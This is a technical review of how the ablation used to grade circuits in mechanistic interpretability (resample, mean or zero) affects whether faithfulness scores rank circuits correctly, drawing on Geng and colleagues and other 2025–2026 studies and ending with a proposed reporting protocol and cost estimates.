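Each circuit gets two scores. Faithfulness, F, is the negative KL divergence from the full model on 100 validation prompts, under resample, mean or zero ablation. Agreement, Q, is the share of answers on 100 other prompts that match the full model's answers, including its mistakes. Geng and colleagues always measured Q under resample ablation, with three replacement prompts for each test prompt. On the greater-than task, Q is instead accuracy, the share of completions that name a later year than the starting one.

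A misranking is a pair in which the circuit with the higher Q has the lower F. Suppose circuit B agrees with the model on 97% of answers and has a KL divergence of 0.30, while circuit W agrees on 94% and has a divergence of 0.25. A researcher who chooses by faithfulness will pick W and lose three percentage points of agreement. The misranking rate is the number of misrankings divided by the total number of pairs, including ties.

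Four of the tasks use language models: IOI, greater-than, docstring completion, and predicting the letters of an acronym. The other ten use InterpBench models, which contain planted circuits. Every task has a reference circuit, either published or planted.

In the first experiment, Geng and colleagues altered the reference circuit directly instead of running a search. They replaced between one component and 75% of the circuit with equally many components from outside it, making 30 random versions at each level. In the second experiment, they ran EAP, EAP-IG, ACDC and Edge-SP (the edge-level form of subnetwork probing) 30 times each per task. This produced 1,680 outputs in total, each the same size as its task's reference circuit. They then compared distinct outputs of the same method.

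### How often faithfulness picks the worse circuit

The table pools the counts from both experiments, leaving out comparisons with the reference circuits. The number in parentheses is the median loss of Q in the misranked pairs, in percentage points.

| Circuits compared | Graded by resampling | Graded with means | Graded with zeros |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language models, edited circuits | 5.7% (1.00) | 15.5% (3.00) | 32.1% (14.11) |
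| Language models, search outputs | 18.0% (0.67) | 27.6% (1.00) | 41.2% (1.67) |
| InterpBench, edited circuits | 3.1% (0.52) | 6.0% (1.54) | 33.2% (13.67) |
| InterpBench, search outputs | 8.7% (0.11) | 12.0% (0.33) | 28.9% (0.37) |

Ties make these rates look better than they are. About 15% of the pairs of search outputs on the language models have the same Q, so no grader could misrank them. Among the remaining pairs, the misranking rate is 21% with resample ablation, 33% with mean ablation and 49% with zero ablation. The rate for zero ablation is barely better than the 50% expected from choosing at random.

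Among the language-model tasks, the grading ablation has the largest effect on Greater-than. The misranking rate among its edited circuits is 4.4% under resampling, 6.2% under mean ablation, and 53.4% under zero ablation. In the pairs misranked under zero ablation, the circuit with the better score is on average 25.5 points less accurate. Circuits with half of their edges swapped average 56% accuracy, compared with 99.7% for the published circuit, but when the published circuit was compared with one of these under zero ablation, the worse circuit got the better faithfulness score in 26 of 30 comparisons. Zero ablation probably damages the model so much that the KL divergence compares two broken circuits.

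The ranking of the three ablations varies across settings. For EAP-IG's outputs on the language models, mean ablation does worst, with a rate of 46.2% against 37.6% for zero ablation and 24.4% for resampling. In comparisons between the published IOI circuit and its edited versions, the rate is 33.9% for mean ablation but only about 4% for each of the others. For Edge-SP on InterpBench, mean ablation does slightly better than resampling (15.4% against 16.2%).

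Search outputs are harder to rank than edited circuits because they resemble each other more. On IOI, the edited circuits' average agreement falls from 99% after one swap to 48% when three quarters of the edges are new, and most graders can distinguish such circuits. EAP-IG's outputs average 98% agreement.

Many of the differences in Q are also tiny. On a task with one answer per prompt, Q is based on 300 answers, so the median loss of 0.67 points in the second row amounts to two answers. If two circuits differed in correctness on 3% of prompts, chance in drawing 100 prompts would alone produce a typical difference of about 1.7 points. For many pairs, a new set of test prompts could therefore change which circuit counts as better. This noise pushes every rate towards 50%, so it does not explain the gaps between ablations. The gaps are even wider for misrankings that lose at least five points,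 which make up 0.7% of the pairs of search outputs on the language models under resampling, 2.6% under means and 9.5% under zeros.

Ranking circuits by logit difference instead of KL divergence does not solve the problem. On the same search outputs, the rates are similar, at 16.4%, 27.0% and 38.2%. But on individual tasks, the measure can matter more than the ablation. For edited IOI circuits under zero ablation, the rate is 20% with KL divergence and 79% with logit difference. Logit difference rewards a circuit for favouring the right name more strongly than the model does.

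### A test of quality that also resamples

Resampling has an advantage in all these comparisons because Q also uses it. A circuit that tolerates activations from other prompts will tend to score well on both F and Q, whether or not it captures the mechanism.

A simple model shows how much this could matter. Suppose a circuit's score under any ablation is the sum of two independent, normally distributed parts that vary equally. One part reflects how well the circuit captures the mechanism and is the same under every ablation. The other reflects how well the circuit suits the replacement values and is unrelated from one ablation to the next. Scores under two different ablations then have a correlation ρ of 0.5. The probability that they put a random pair of circuits in opposite orders is

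arccos(ρ) / π = 1/3.

If Q used resampling, the misranking rate would be 0% for resampling and 33% for both means and zeros, even though all three ablations measure the mechanism equally well. If Q used means instead, the rate for means would be 0%.

This model treats mean and zero ablation alike, but mean ablation is closer to resampling because zero ablation also removes constant signals. The shared ablation could therefore in principle produce the whole ordering, with resampling first, mean ablation second and zero ablation last.

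The comparisons with planted circuits depend less on Q, because there is a separate reason to call the planted circuit better than an edited version of it. Geng and colleagues made 1,769 such comparisons on InterpBench. Resampling misranked 50 of them, means 84 and zeros 539. Resampling made fewer errors than means on four tasks, more on four others and the same number on two. Its lead over means is therefore much less consistent when the better circuit is known in advance.

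Zero ablation still does far worse, perhaps partly because it alone deletes constant signals from outside the planted circuit that InterpBench models can rely on.

Under resampling, F and Q use the same kind of ablation, so a difference in ablation cannot explain their 18.0% disagreement rate. The disagreements must come from the prompts or from what the two scores measure. A small shift in probability can lower Q by changing the top answer, while a larger shift that leaves the top answer in place lowers only F. Compared with resampling, grading with means raises the disagreement rate by about 10 points, and grading with zeros raises it by about 23.

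Whether these grades are matched or mismatched also depends on the ablation used in the search. Geng and colleagues do not state which ablation their searches used, only that they ran the released implementations with some adaptations. ACDC, EAP-IG, and Conmy and colleagues' version of subnetwork probing normally use corrupted prompts, so most of the searches, and perhaps all, probably used a form of resampling.

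If the searches used resampling, then the search, the grade and the test of quality all used the same ablation in the resampling column, and faithfulness still put 21% of the untied pairs in the wrong order. Matching the ablation at every step doesn't ensure that faithfulness picks the better circuit, even by a standard that favours the matched grader. The experiments cannot show an advantage from matching, because that would require circuits found with mean or zero ablation.

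### What an ablation-free test would need

Geng and colleagues tried three measures of faithfulness but used resampling for Q each time. Any test that runs a circuit on its own faces the same problem, because the rest of the model has to receive some value. Researchers can avoid ablation only if they already know the right circuit, since they can then compare lists of edges without running anything.

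Researchers could already make this comparison with the edited circuits, using the number of swapped components to measure how far each circuit is from the planted one. They could count how often each grading ablation gives the higher score to the circuit with fewer swaps. Individual pairs would be unreliable, since losing one important edge can do more damage than losing ten unimportant ones, but averages over thousands of pairs should still be informative.

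Even a list of known edges is not fully neutral, as Miller and colleagues showed with the X-Proportion model. Conmy and colleagues had earlier seen a sign of this when ACDC recovered the correct edges of both their compiled models perfectly using zeros but did poorly using corrupted prompts.

No such list exists for ordinary language models. When Gupta and colleagues resampled nodes in GPT-2 small on the IOI task, some nodes outside the published circuit had larger effects than some inside it. Published circuits are useful starting points for edits, but a different circuit may be better. On docstring completion, the published circuit agrees with the model on only 34% of answers under resampling, and the circuits found by three of the four search methods agree more often on average.

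A practical alternative is to measure Q under all three ablations and tabulate the misranking rates, with graders in the rows and versions of Q in the columns. If resampling had the lowest rate in every column, it would be the best grader. If each ablation had the lowest rate in its own column, the published ordering would mostly reflect the choice of resampling for Q. The circuits already exist, so the extra columns would require only more runs of the models.

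None of these versions of Q would show that a circuit works the same way as the model. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, makes this point about sparse approximations of model components, noting that many different sorting algorithms produce the same result. Geng and colleagues likewise say that their results establish a failure to rank circuits by behaviour but do not identify the mechanism.

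### Context distortion

Geng and colleagues attribute misranking partly to context distortion. A circuit's components still run during the test, but many of their inputs come from ablated components. A name mover head in an IOI circuit, for example, reads a residual stream that contains the outputs of all earlier layers. If most of those outputs come from a sentence about Alice, the head must extract "Mary" from a mixture it would never receive in normal use. Such mixtures may degrade some circuits' performance more than others'.

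Resampling can also have this problem, because activations taken from real prompts can be unrealistic in combination. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, give a geometric proof. Suppose a model's normal activations fill a disc of radius r around the origin. The points (r, 0) and (0, r) are on its edge. Combining the first coordinate of the first point with the second coordinate of the second gives (r, r), which is r√2 from the centre and so outside the disc. They also measured three common interventions in real models, and each moved activations away from their normal distribution.

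Such a departure can be harmless if it doesn't affect later layers. It causes trouble when it activates a dormant pathway, as in the toy network of Makelov and colleagues. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) planted such pathways in four language models. The pathways are inactive on every benchmark prompt but can become active when an intervention pushes activations out of their normal range. DAS found them readily. On a pronoun task, 81% to 100% of its successes depended mainly on the planted pathways when these involved unusual activity in single neurons. An optimised search can therefore exploit pathways that its own intervention activates, which is the main worry about matched scores.

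It is less clear how often this happens without planted pathways. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, Liu and Chen found that at most 0.8% of successful interventions depended on neurons outside their normal range. In Qwen2.5-7B, the figure was about 30% for a restricted form of DAS on subject–verb agreement. Their check is unreliable when every neuron stays within its normal range and only the combination is unusual. Their interventions also changed the activation at a single layer and position, whereas testing a small circuit means replacing most of the model's connections. Their low rates are therefore weak evidence about circuits.

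### Restoring the original signals

If altered inputs cause a misranking, giving some of the original inputs back should correct it. Geng and colleagues tested this on 100 misranked pairs of circuits from the search experiment. They did the following for each pair:

1. They stored the intact model's activations on each prompt.
2. They grouped the connections outside the circuits by the node that receives them, and picked a random set of these groups.
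3. They gave the chosen connections their original activations and left all the other replacements in place.
4. They checked whether the circuit with the higher Q now had the higher faithfulness on the validation prompts. If so, they repeated the check on the test prompts with the same set of groups.

They tried restoring sets of five sizes, from 80% of the groups down to 5%, with ten attempts at each size. In 96 of the 100 pairs, at least one set corrected the order on both groups of prompts. These were 49 of the 50 pairs misranked under resampling, 23 of the 25 under means and 24 of the 25 under zeros. In 60 pairs, it was enough to restore about 5% of the groups, typically the inputs to a single node.

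The result shows that the ranking of two circuits can depend on a few inputs from outside both circuits. The success under resampling also supports the geometric argument, since real activations from another prompt evidently do not guarantee suitable surroundings. Researchers who use resampling both to find a circuit and to grade it face this problem too.

It is weaker evidence that context distortion caused the original errors. With up to 50 attempts, some sets of connections might reverse a pair by chance. If each set had only a 6% chance of doing so on both groups of prompts, 50 independent attempts would succeed at least once 95% of the time. The real attempts were not independent, because Geng and colleagues drew smaller sets from larger ones that had worked. The test prompts guard against a correction that fits only the validation prompts, but not against luck in the choice of connections.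 Results from the large sets are especially hard to interpret, because both circuits would reproduce the full model exactly and tie if every outside connection carried its original activation. Restoring 80% of the groups therefore leaves only small differences to reverse.

Geng and colleagues say they ran no matched random controls. A useful control would apply the same procedure to pairs that faithfulness already ranks correctly. If restoring signals caused nearly as many of these pairs to be misranked, the experiment would show that rankings are fragile, but not that the original context makes them more accurate.

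Geng and colleagues also did not measure Q again after restoring the signals. This matters most for the 50 pairs misranked under resampling, because their Q was measured in the same kind of altered context as their original faithfulness. If that context favoured the wrong circuit, it could have affected Q too. Measuring Q with the restored signals would show whether the supposedly better circuit remains better. Geng and colleagues acknowledge that restored signals may also supply information that neither circuit would compute on its own.

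The selection of the 100 pairs limits what the 96% means. The circuits in every pair differed in Q by at least 0.5 points, and faithfulness had to misrank them on both the validation and the test prompts. Among the InterpBench search outputs, at least three quarters of the misrankings under resampling involved a difference in Q of less than 0.2 points, so the 0.5-point minimum excluded most of them. The selection also spread the pairs over all 51 combinations of task and search method that had eligible pairs, rather than in proportion to how often each combination produced errors. The 96% is therefore a success rate for persistent misrankings with relatively large differences in Q, and multiplying it by the 18.0% would not give a valid estimate of how much misranking comes from context distortion. A random sample of all misranked pairs, with Q measured on enough new prompts to confirm which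 circuit is better, would allow such an estimate.

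## What studies report now, and how to report results across ablations

A faithfulness score is hard to interpret without a full description of the ablation used to compute it. Miller and colleagues divide an ablation method into six choices.

| Choice | Main options |
|---|---|
| Granularity | Layers, heads and MLP layers, single neurons, or learned features |
| Component | Nodes, edges, or whole paths from input to output |
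| Value | Zeros, means, noise, or activations from another prompt |
| Token positions | All of them, or only those the circuit specifies |
| Direction | Destroy original activations in a normal run, or restore them in a corrupted run |
| Set | The circuit, or everything outside it |

The last two choices determine what result to expect from a good circuit. If researchers ablate everything outside the circuit on ordinary prompts, the model's performance should stay about the same. If they run the model on corrupted prompts and restore the circuit's original activations, its performance should recover. The second test isolates the circuit less well because the restored signals can also reach the output through connections outside the circuit.

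Miller and colleagues used these categories to survey seven studies from 2020 to 2023, and no two made the same six choices. In two of the seven, the search and the test also differed. Wang and colleagues searched over paths but graded whole heads, and the docstring study searched at specific token positions but graded at all of them. The survey gives only one replacement value per study. It lists the mean for the IOI circuit, although Wang and colleagues searched with activations from individual prompts. Readers therefore need the six-part description twice, once for the search and once for the test, to tell whether the two ablations match.

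### Ten studies from 2025 and 2026

More recent studies often use several ablations, sometimes in ways that are hard to follow. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for small sets of MLP neurons that control subject–verb agreement in Llama-3.1-8B. Their search compared each neuron's activation with its value on a counterfactual prompt when the training prompts were paired, and with zero when they were not. The main experiments graded both kinds of circuit with mean ablation, so neither search used the same baseline as the test.

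An appendix regrades the circuits found on unpaired prompts using zero ablation, which does match the ablation used to find them. The main conclusions hold under both grading methods: activations inside the MLP layers give smaller circuits than the layers' outputs do, and relevance patching finds better circuits than integrated gradients.

Arora and colleagues need only one more set of grades for a useful comparison. They could also grade the circuits found with counterfactual ablation under zero ablation, and measure how much better the circuits found with zero ablation score. Subtracting the same difference under mean ablation, which neither search used, would remove most of the effect of circuit quality and leave an estimate of the benefit of matching.

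The table below lists this study with nine others. The nine include *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (Rai, Geva and Yao, 2026), which compares circuits found on different kinds of prompt, and *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Seth, Gosalia and colleagues, 2026), which describes the CircuitKIT software. The studies are a convenience sample, so the table shows the variety of current practice but not how common each practice is. A dash in the last column means that the study uses no grading ablations beyond those in its main evaluation.

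| Study | Discovery ablation | Main grading ablation | Further grading ablations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mueller and colleagues | Means, counterfactuals, optimal constants | Counterfactuals | – |
| Gao and colleagues | Means | Means | – |
| Rai and colleagues | Counterfactuals | Counterfactuals | – |
| *Beyond Transfer Accuracy* | Means | Means | Zeros |
| Bayat Makou and colleagues | Resampling | Resampling | Means, zeros |
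| Seth and colleagues | Counterfactuals in four of six methods | Counterfactuals | Zeros |
| Arora and colleagues | Counterfactuals or zeros | Means | Zeros, counterfactuals |
| Li and Subramani | Corrupted inputs | Zeros | Means |
| Zhang and colleagues | Individual corrupted prompts | Resampling and means | Optimal constants |
| Geng and colleagues | Not stated | Resampling, means and zeros | – |

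Seven of the ten studies grade with more than one ablation, and all seven date from 2026. Researchers have evidently heeded the warning that scores depend on the ablation used for grading. But only Mueller and colleagues and Arora and colleagues vary the ablation used for discovery, and none of the ten studies tests every combination of its discovery and grading ablations.

Grading with a second ablation can also add less information than expected. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) studies off-by-one addition, in which the examples in a prompt teach the model to add one to every sum. Ablating the heads responsible made the model return to ordinary addition on 100% of prompts, whether the replacement was zeros, means or a value specific to each prompt. This is good evidence that the heads matter, but it doesn't show whether one ablation does more damage than another, because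 all three gave the maximum score.

*Beyond Transfer Accuracy* uses zero ablation, its second grading method, only as a sensitivity check. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) gives its additional grading methods a more central role. It tests fixed sets of heads by removal and by patching in two directions to measure how much the effect depends on the replacement. It does not assume that a single circuit must hold under every ablation.

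Some researchers have instead settled on one ablation for grading. *Same Task, Different Circuits* (2025), a study of models that process both images and text, ablates everything outside its circuits with counterfactual activations and calls this standard procedure, citing MIB. A shared standard makes scores easier to compare across papers. It also means that every paper reports scores under only that ablation, which favours searches that use counterfactuals if matching the search and grading ablations raises scores.

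### What researchers have proposed

Miller and colleagues ask researchers to describe their procedure precisely and to consider which task they expect the circuit to perform. They say that a circuit defined by edges should be tested with edge ablation, and one defined at particular token positions with position-specific ablation. They also encourage researchers to report worst-case as well as average performance.

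Seth and colleagues built CircuitKIT partly in response to this work. It grades a circuit by counterfactual patching and separately by zero or mean ablation, and reports both results. The toolkit also compares circuits with random ones of the same size. The table shows six search methods on the IOI task in GPT-2 small. EAP-GP is a version of EAP-IG that takes gradients along an adaptive path instead of a straight line, and IBCircuit learns a mask without counterfactual prompts. The times cover the search and both grades.

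| Search method | Graded with counterfactuals | Graded with zeros | Time in seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 1.000 | 0.883 | 66 |
| EAP-IG | 1.000 | 0.698 | 87 |
| EAP-GP | 1.000 | 0.217 | 140 |
| ACDC | 0.208 | 0.039 | 3,322 |
| IBCircuit | 0.490 | 0.709 | 63 |
| CD-T | 0.894 | 1.000 | 25 |

The three EAP methods tie for first place under counterfactual ablation, which they also use in their searches. Under zero ablation, their scores differ widely, and CD-T rises from fourth place to first. The four methods that search with counterfactuals average 0.80 under counterfactual grading, compared with 0.69 for the other two. Under zero ablation, they average 0.46, compared with 0.85. An advantage from matching the search and grading ablations would produce this pattern, but other differences between the methods could too, since each row changes the algorithm as well as the ablation. For instance,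 ACDC's low scores come partly from forcing its edges into a fixed number of nodes.

Other proposals address standards of evidence more broadly. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026) calls for shared guidelines and offers four example criteria for circuits: they should preserve the model's behavior within a tolerance set in advance, localize the effect, contain no unnecessary parts and hold up when the data change. None specifies an ablation, so a circuit could meet the first criterion with mean ablation and fail it with resampling. *Position* (2026) audits ten interpretability papers and argues that researchers must disclose the assumptions behind their causal claims. By that standard, researchers must disclose their choice of replacement value.

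### A table format to copy

Rai and colleagues publish a table showing how circuits found on one set of prompts score on another. Studies of ablation lack a similar table for circuits found with one ablation and graded with another. Rai and colleagues wrote several variants of each task, searched for a circuit on each variant, and graded the resulting circuits on related variants. They used counterfactual ablation for both the search and the grading. The example below comes from the IOI task in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, where some prompts add a filler sentence and others name three people.

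| Circuit found on | Graded on two-person prompts | Graded on prompts with filler | Graded on three-person prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-person prompts | 0.90 | 0.83 | 0.57 |
| Prompts with filler | 0.92 | 0.98 | 0.73 |
| Three-person prompts | 0.98 | 0.91 | 0.98 |

On the diagonal alone, all three circuits look good, with scores from 0.90 to 0.98. Within each column, the matched circuit scores 0.05 below the average of the other two on two-person prompts, 0.11 above it on prompts with filler and 0.33 above it on three-person prompts, for an average advantage of 0.13. The same calculation with ablations in place of prompt variants would measure how much a circuit gains from being graded with the ablation used to find it.

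Rai and colleagues' reporting has other features worth copying. They print scores as measured, including the 125 of 817 that fall below 0 or above 1, and they plan to release every entry at ten circuit sizes. They also advise against drawing conclusions about mechanisms from comparisons between circuits that fail on the kind of prompt used to find them. Of 59 circuits found with EAP, 17 scored below 0.3 on such prompts.

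### A reporting protocol

The following protocol is a new synthesis, not an established standard. It combines practices from the studies named in each step with the crossed design that Blücher and colleagues used for image explanations. The synthesis also includes the advice to use an unmatched grader, put random circuits in every column and state expectations in advance.

1. Name both ablations. Give the six-part description of Miller and colleagues for the search and again for the test. For the IOI circuit, the two would differ in component (paths or whole heads), value (individual prompts or means) and set (one path at a time or everything outside the circuit). Add the output measure, the source of the replacement prompts and the number of prompts in each mean.
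2. Publish the crossed table at equal circuit size. Run the same algorithm on the same prompts with each discovery ablation, and fix the size before grading, because choosing it by the score under one ablation favours that ablation. Include at least one grading ablation that no search used, so that one column has no matched circuit.
3. Grade random circuits of the same size in every column.
4. Compare circuits within columns, since a comparison along a row also reflects how harsh each grader is.
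5. Use fresh prompts and fresh replacement draws for the final grades. Geng and colleagues also set aside separate prompts for calculating means, and they used the same replacement prompts for every circuit, so that no circuit got an easier draw.
6. Report the uncertainty of the differences between circuits, including the variation from repeating the search.
7. State which question each ablation asks. On the IOI task, for example, zeros also test whether the circuit can work out that a name is due, and means do not. Say before grading which results would count against the circuit.

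Random circuits show how much of a score any circuit of that size would get. In *Beyond Transfer Accuracy*, the circuit in Llama-3.2-1B kept 81% of the model's accuracy on Indonesian and 103% on Buginese, while random heads from outside the circuit kept 43% and 88%. The circuit's lead over random heads is therefore 38 points on Indonesian but only 15 on Buginese, even though its raw score is higher on Buginese. Random scores can also differ between ablations, so a baseline measured under one ablation cannot be used for another. Bayat Makou and colleagues compared each of their 75 circuits with 100 random edge sets of the same size under resampling ablation, and every circuit beat all 100. Repeating this with mean and zero ablation would show whether low scores under those ablations still exceed chance.

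To estimate uncertainty, Rai and colleagues drew two random resamples of a 200-prompt test set, measured the difference between a circuit's scores on the two, and repeated this 2,000 times. They used the 95th percentile of these differences as the noise floor. The median floor was 5.6 percentage points, with a range of 1.3 to 21.9. Since this kind of noise shrinks with the square root of the number of prompts, halving it would take about 800 prompts.

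They excluded another variant, whose floor was about 122 points. The full and fully ablated models scored almost the same on it, so the faithfulness formula divided by a number close to zero. A grading ablation could cause the same problem, which would make its column useless for comparing circuits.

Two circuits in the same column can be compared more precisely because they share their test prompts. Geng and colleagues resample prompts but keep each pair's measurements together, so prompts that are hard for both circuits add less noise to the difference. Neither this method nor the noise floor covers variation in the search. When Rai and colleagues split one variant's prompts into two halves and searched on each, the two circuits had a Jaccard overlap of only 0.58. Méloux and colleagues measure this variation by rerunning the whole search on 100 resampled datasets, and they recommend routinely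 reporting stability. Even five searches per ablation would show whether a lead of a few points is likely to recur.

### What the full table costs

One objection to the protocol is that it requires too many runs. Suppose researchers search with resampling, means and zeros, then grade each circuit with those three ablations and with optimal constants. That takes three searches and 3 × 4 = 12 grades. The table below counts evaluations, where one evaluation is one run of a circuit on the test set under one ablation. It also includes 20 random circuits and the baselines for the faithfulness formula.

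| | One search per ablation | Five searches per ablation | Smaller version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searches | 3 | 15 | 1 |
| Evaluations of found circuits | 12 | 60 | 2 |
| Evaluations of random circuits | 80 | 80 | 40 |
| Evaluations of the fully ablated model | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Evaluations of the full model | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Total evaluations | 97 | 145 | 45 |

Most evaluations take little compute. With 200 test prompts and three resampling draws per prompt, one circuit needs 600 runs of the model under resample ablation, 200 under mean ablation and 200 under zero ablation. Testing three found circuits, 20 random ones and the fully ablated model therefore takes 24,000 runs, plus 200 for the full model and some shared runs to compute the replacement values. ACDC tests each of the 32,491 edges in GPT-2 small at least once, so a single ACDC search on a single prompt takes more runs than filling all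 three columns.

The timings from Seth and colleagues also suggest that running time is not a problem for small models. An EAP search and two grades took 66 seconds. Six such runs would produce 12 grades in under seven minutes, even though they would repeat each search unnecessarily. Researchers would also need little new code, because the AutoCircuit library from Miller and colleagues supports zero, mean and resample ablation.

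Optimal constants take the most compute. Li and Janson trained them for 10,000 batches per circuit, or 240,000 batches for 24 circuits, counting the fully ablated model as an empty circuit. Researchers could grade fewer random circuits in that column, or replace it with a grader that needs less compute and that no search used, such as resampling from a different set of prompts. The objection about compute is stronger for models with billions of parameters and for slow searches. An ACDC search took Seth and colleagues 55 minutes on GPT-2 small, so 15 searches would take nearly 14 hours, and a larger model has many more edges to test.

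### When an ablation changes the task

A second objection is that a circuit need not perform well under an ablation that changes its task. This is correct if, as Miller and colleagues argue, the ablation helps define the task.

The protocol does not require a circuit to score well in every column. A low score under an ablation outside the claim marks the limit of that claim and helps readers avoid applying the circuit too widely. The seventh step also prevents researchers from using the objection as an excuse after the fact. If they say in advance that their circuit leaves out constant signals, a low score under zero ablation confirms what they said. Researchers who discover the exemption only after seeing the score should test it by adding the missing signal and grading the circuit again.

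The objection does not apply to mean ablation and resample ablation over the same prompts, because both remove the same information. If a circuit scores well under only one of them, its score depends on the replacement values.

### A smaller version

Researchers who cannot produce the full table can report one matched grade and one mismatched grade, with random circuits graded under both. They should give their reason for choosing the mismatched ablation. Mean ablation over the same prompts is a good choice after a search with resampling, and resampling works after a search with means. Mean ablation is also suitable after a search with zeros, because that search had to include the constant signals that means preserve, so their absence could not explain a low score.

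*Beyond Transfer Accuracy* comes close to this version. It grades with mean ablation as the matched method and zero ablation as the mismatched one, and it includes random heads for comparison. Its means come from a set of examples with equal numbers of each label. Resampling individual activations from that same set would be a more informative second test than zero ablation, because it would change the inserted values without removing additional information.

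Grading one circuit under two ablations cannot measure the matched advantage, but it can reveal a fragile result. If the circuit beats random ones by a wide margin under the matched ablation and by almost nothing under the other, researchers should limit their claim to the ablation they used in the search. A second search, using the other ablation, would extend this row of two grades to a two-by-two table. With two searches and four grades, this is the smallest design that can separate the effect of matching from the quality of the circuits.
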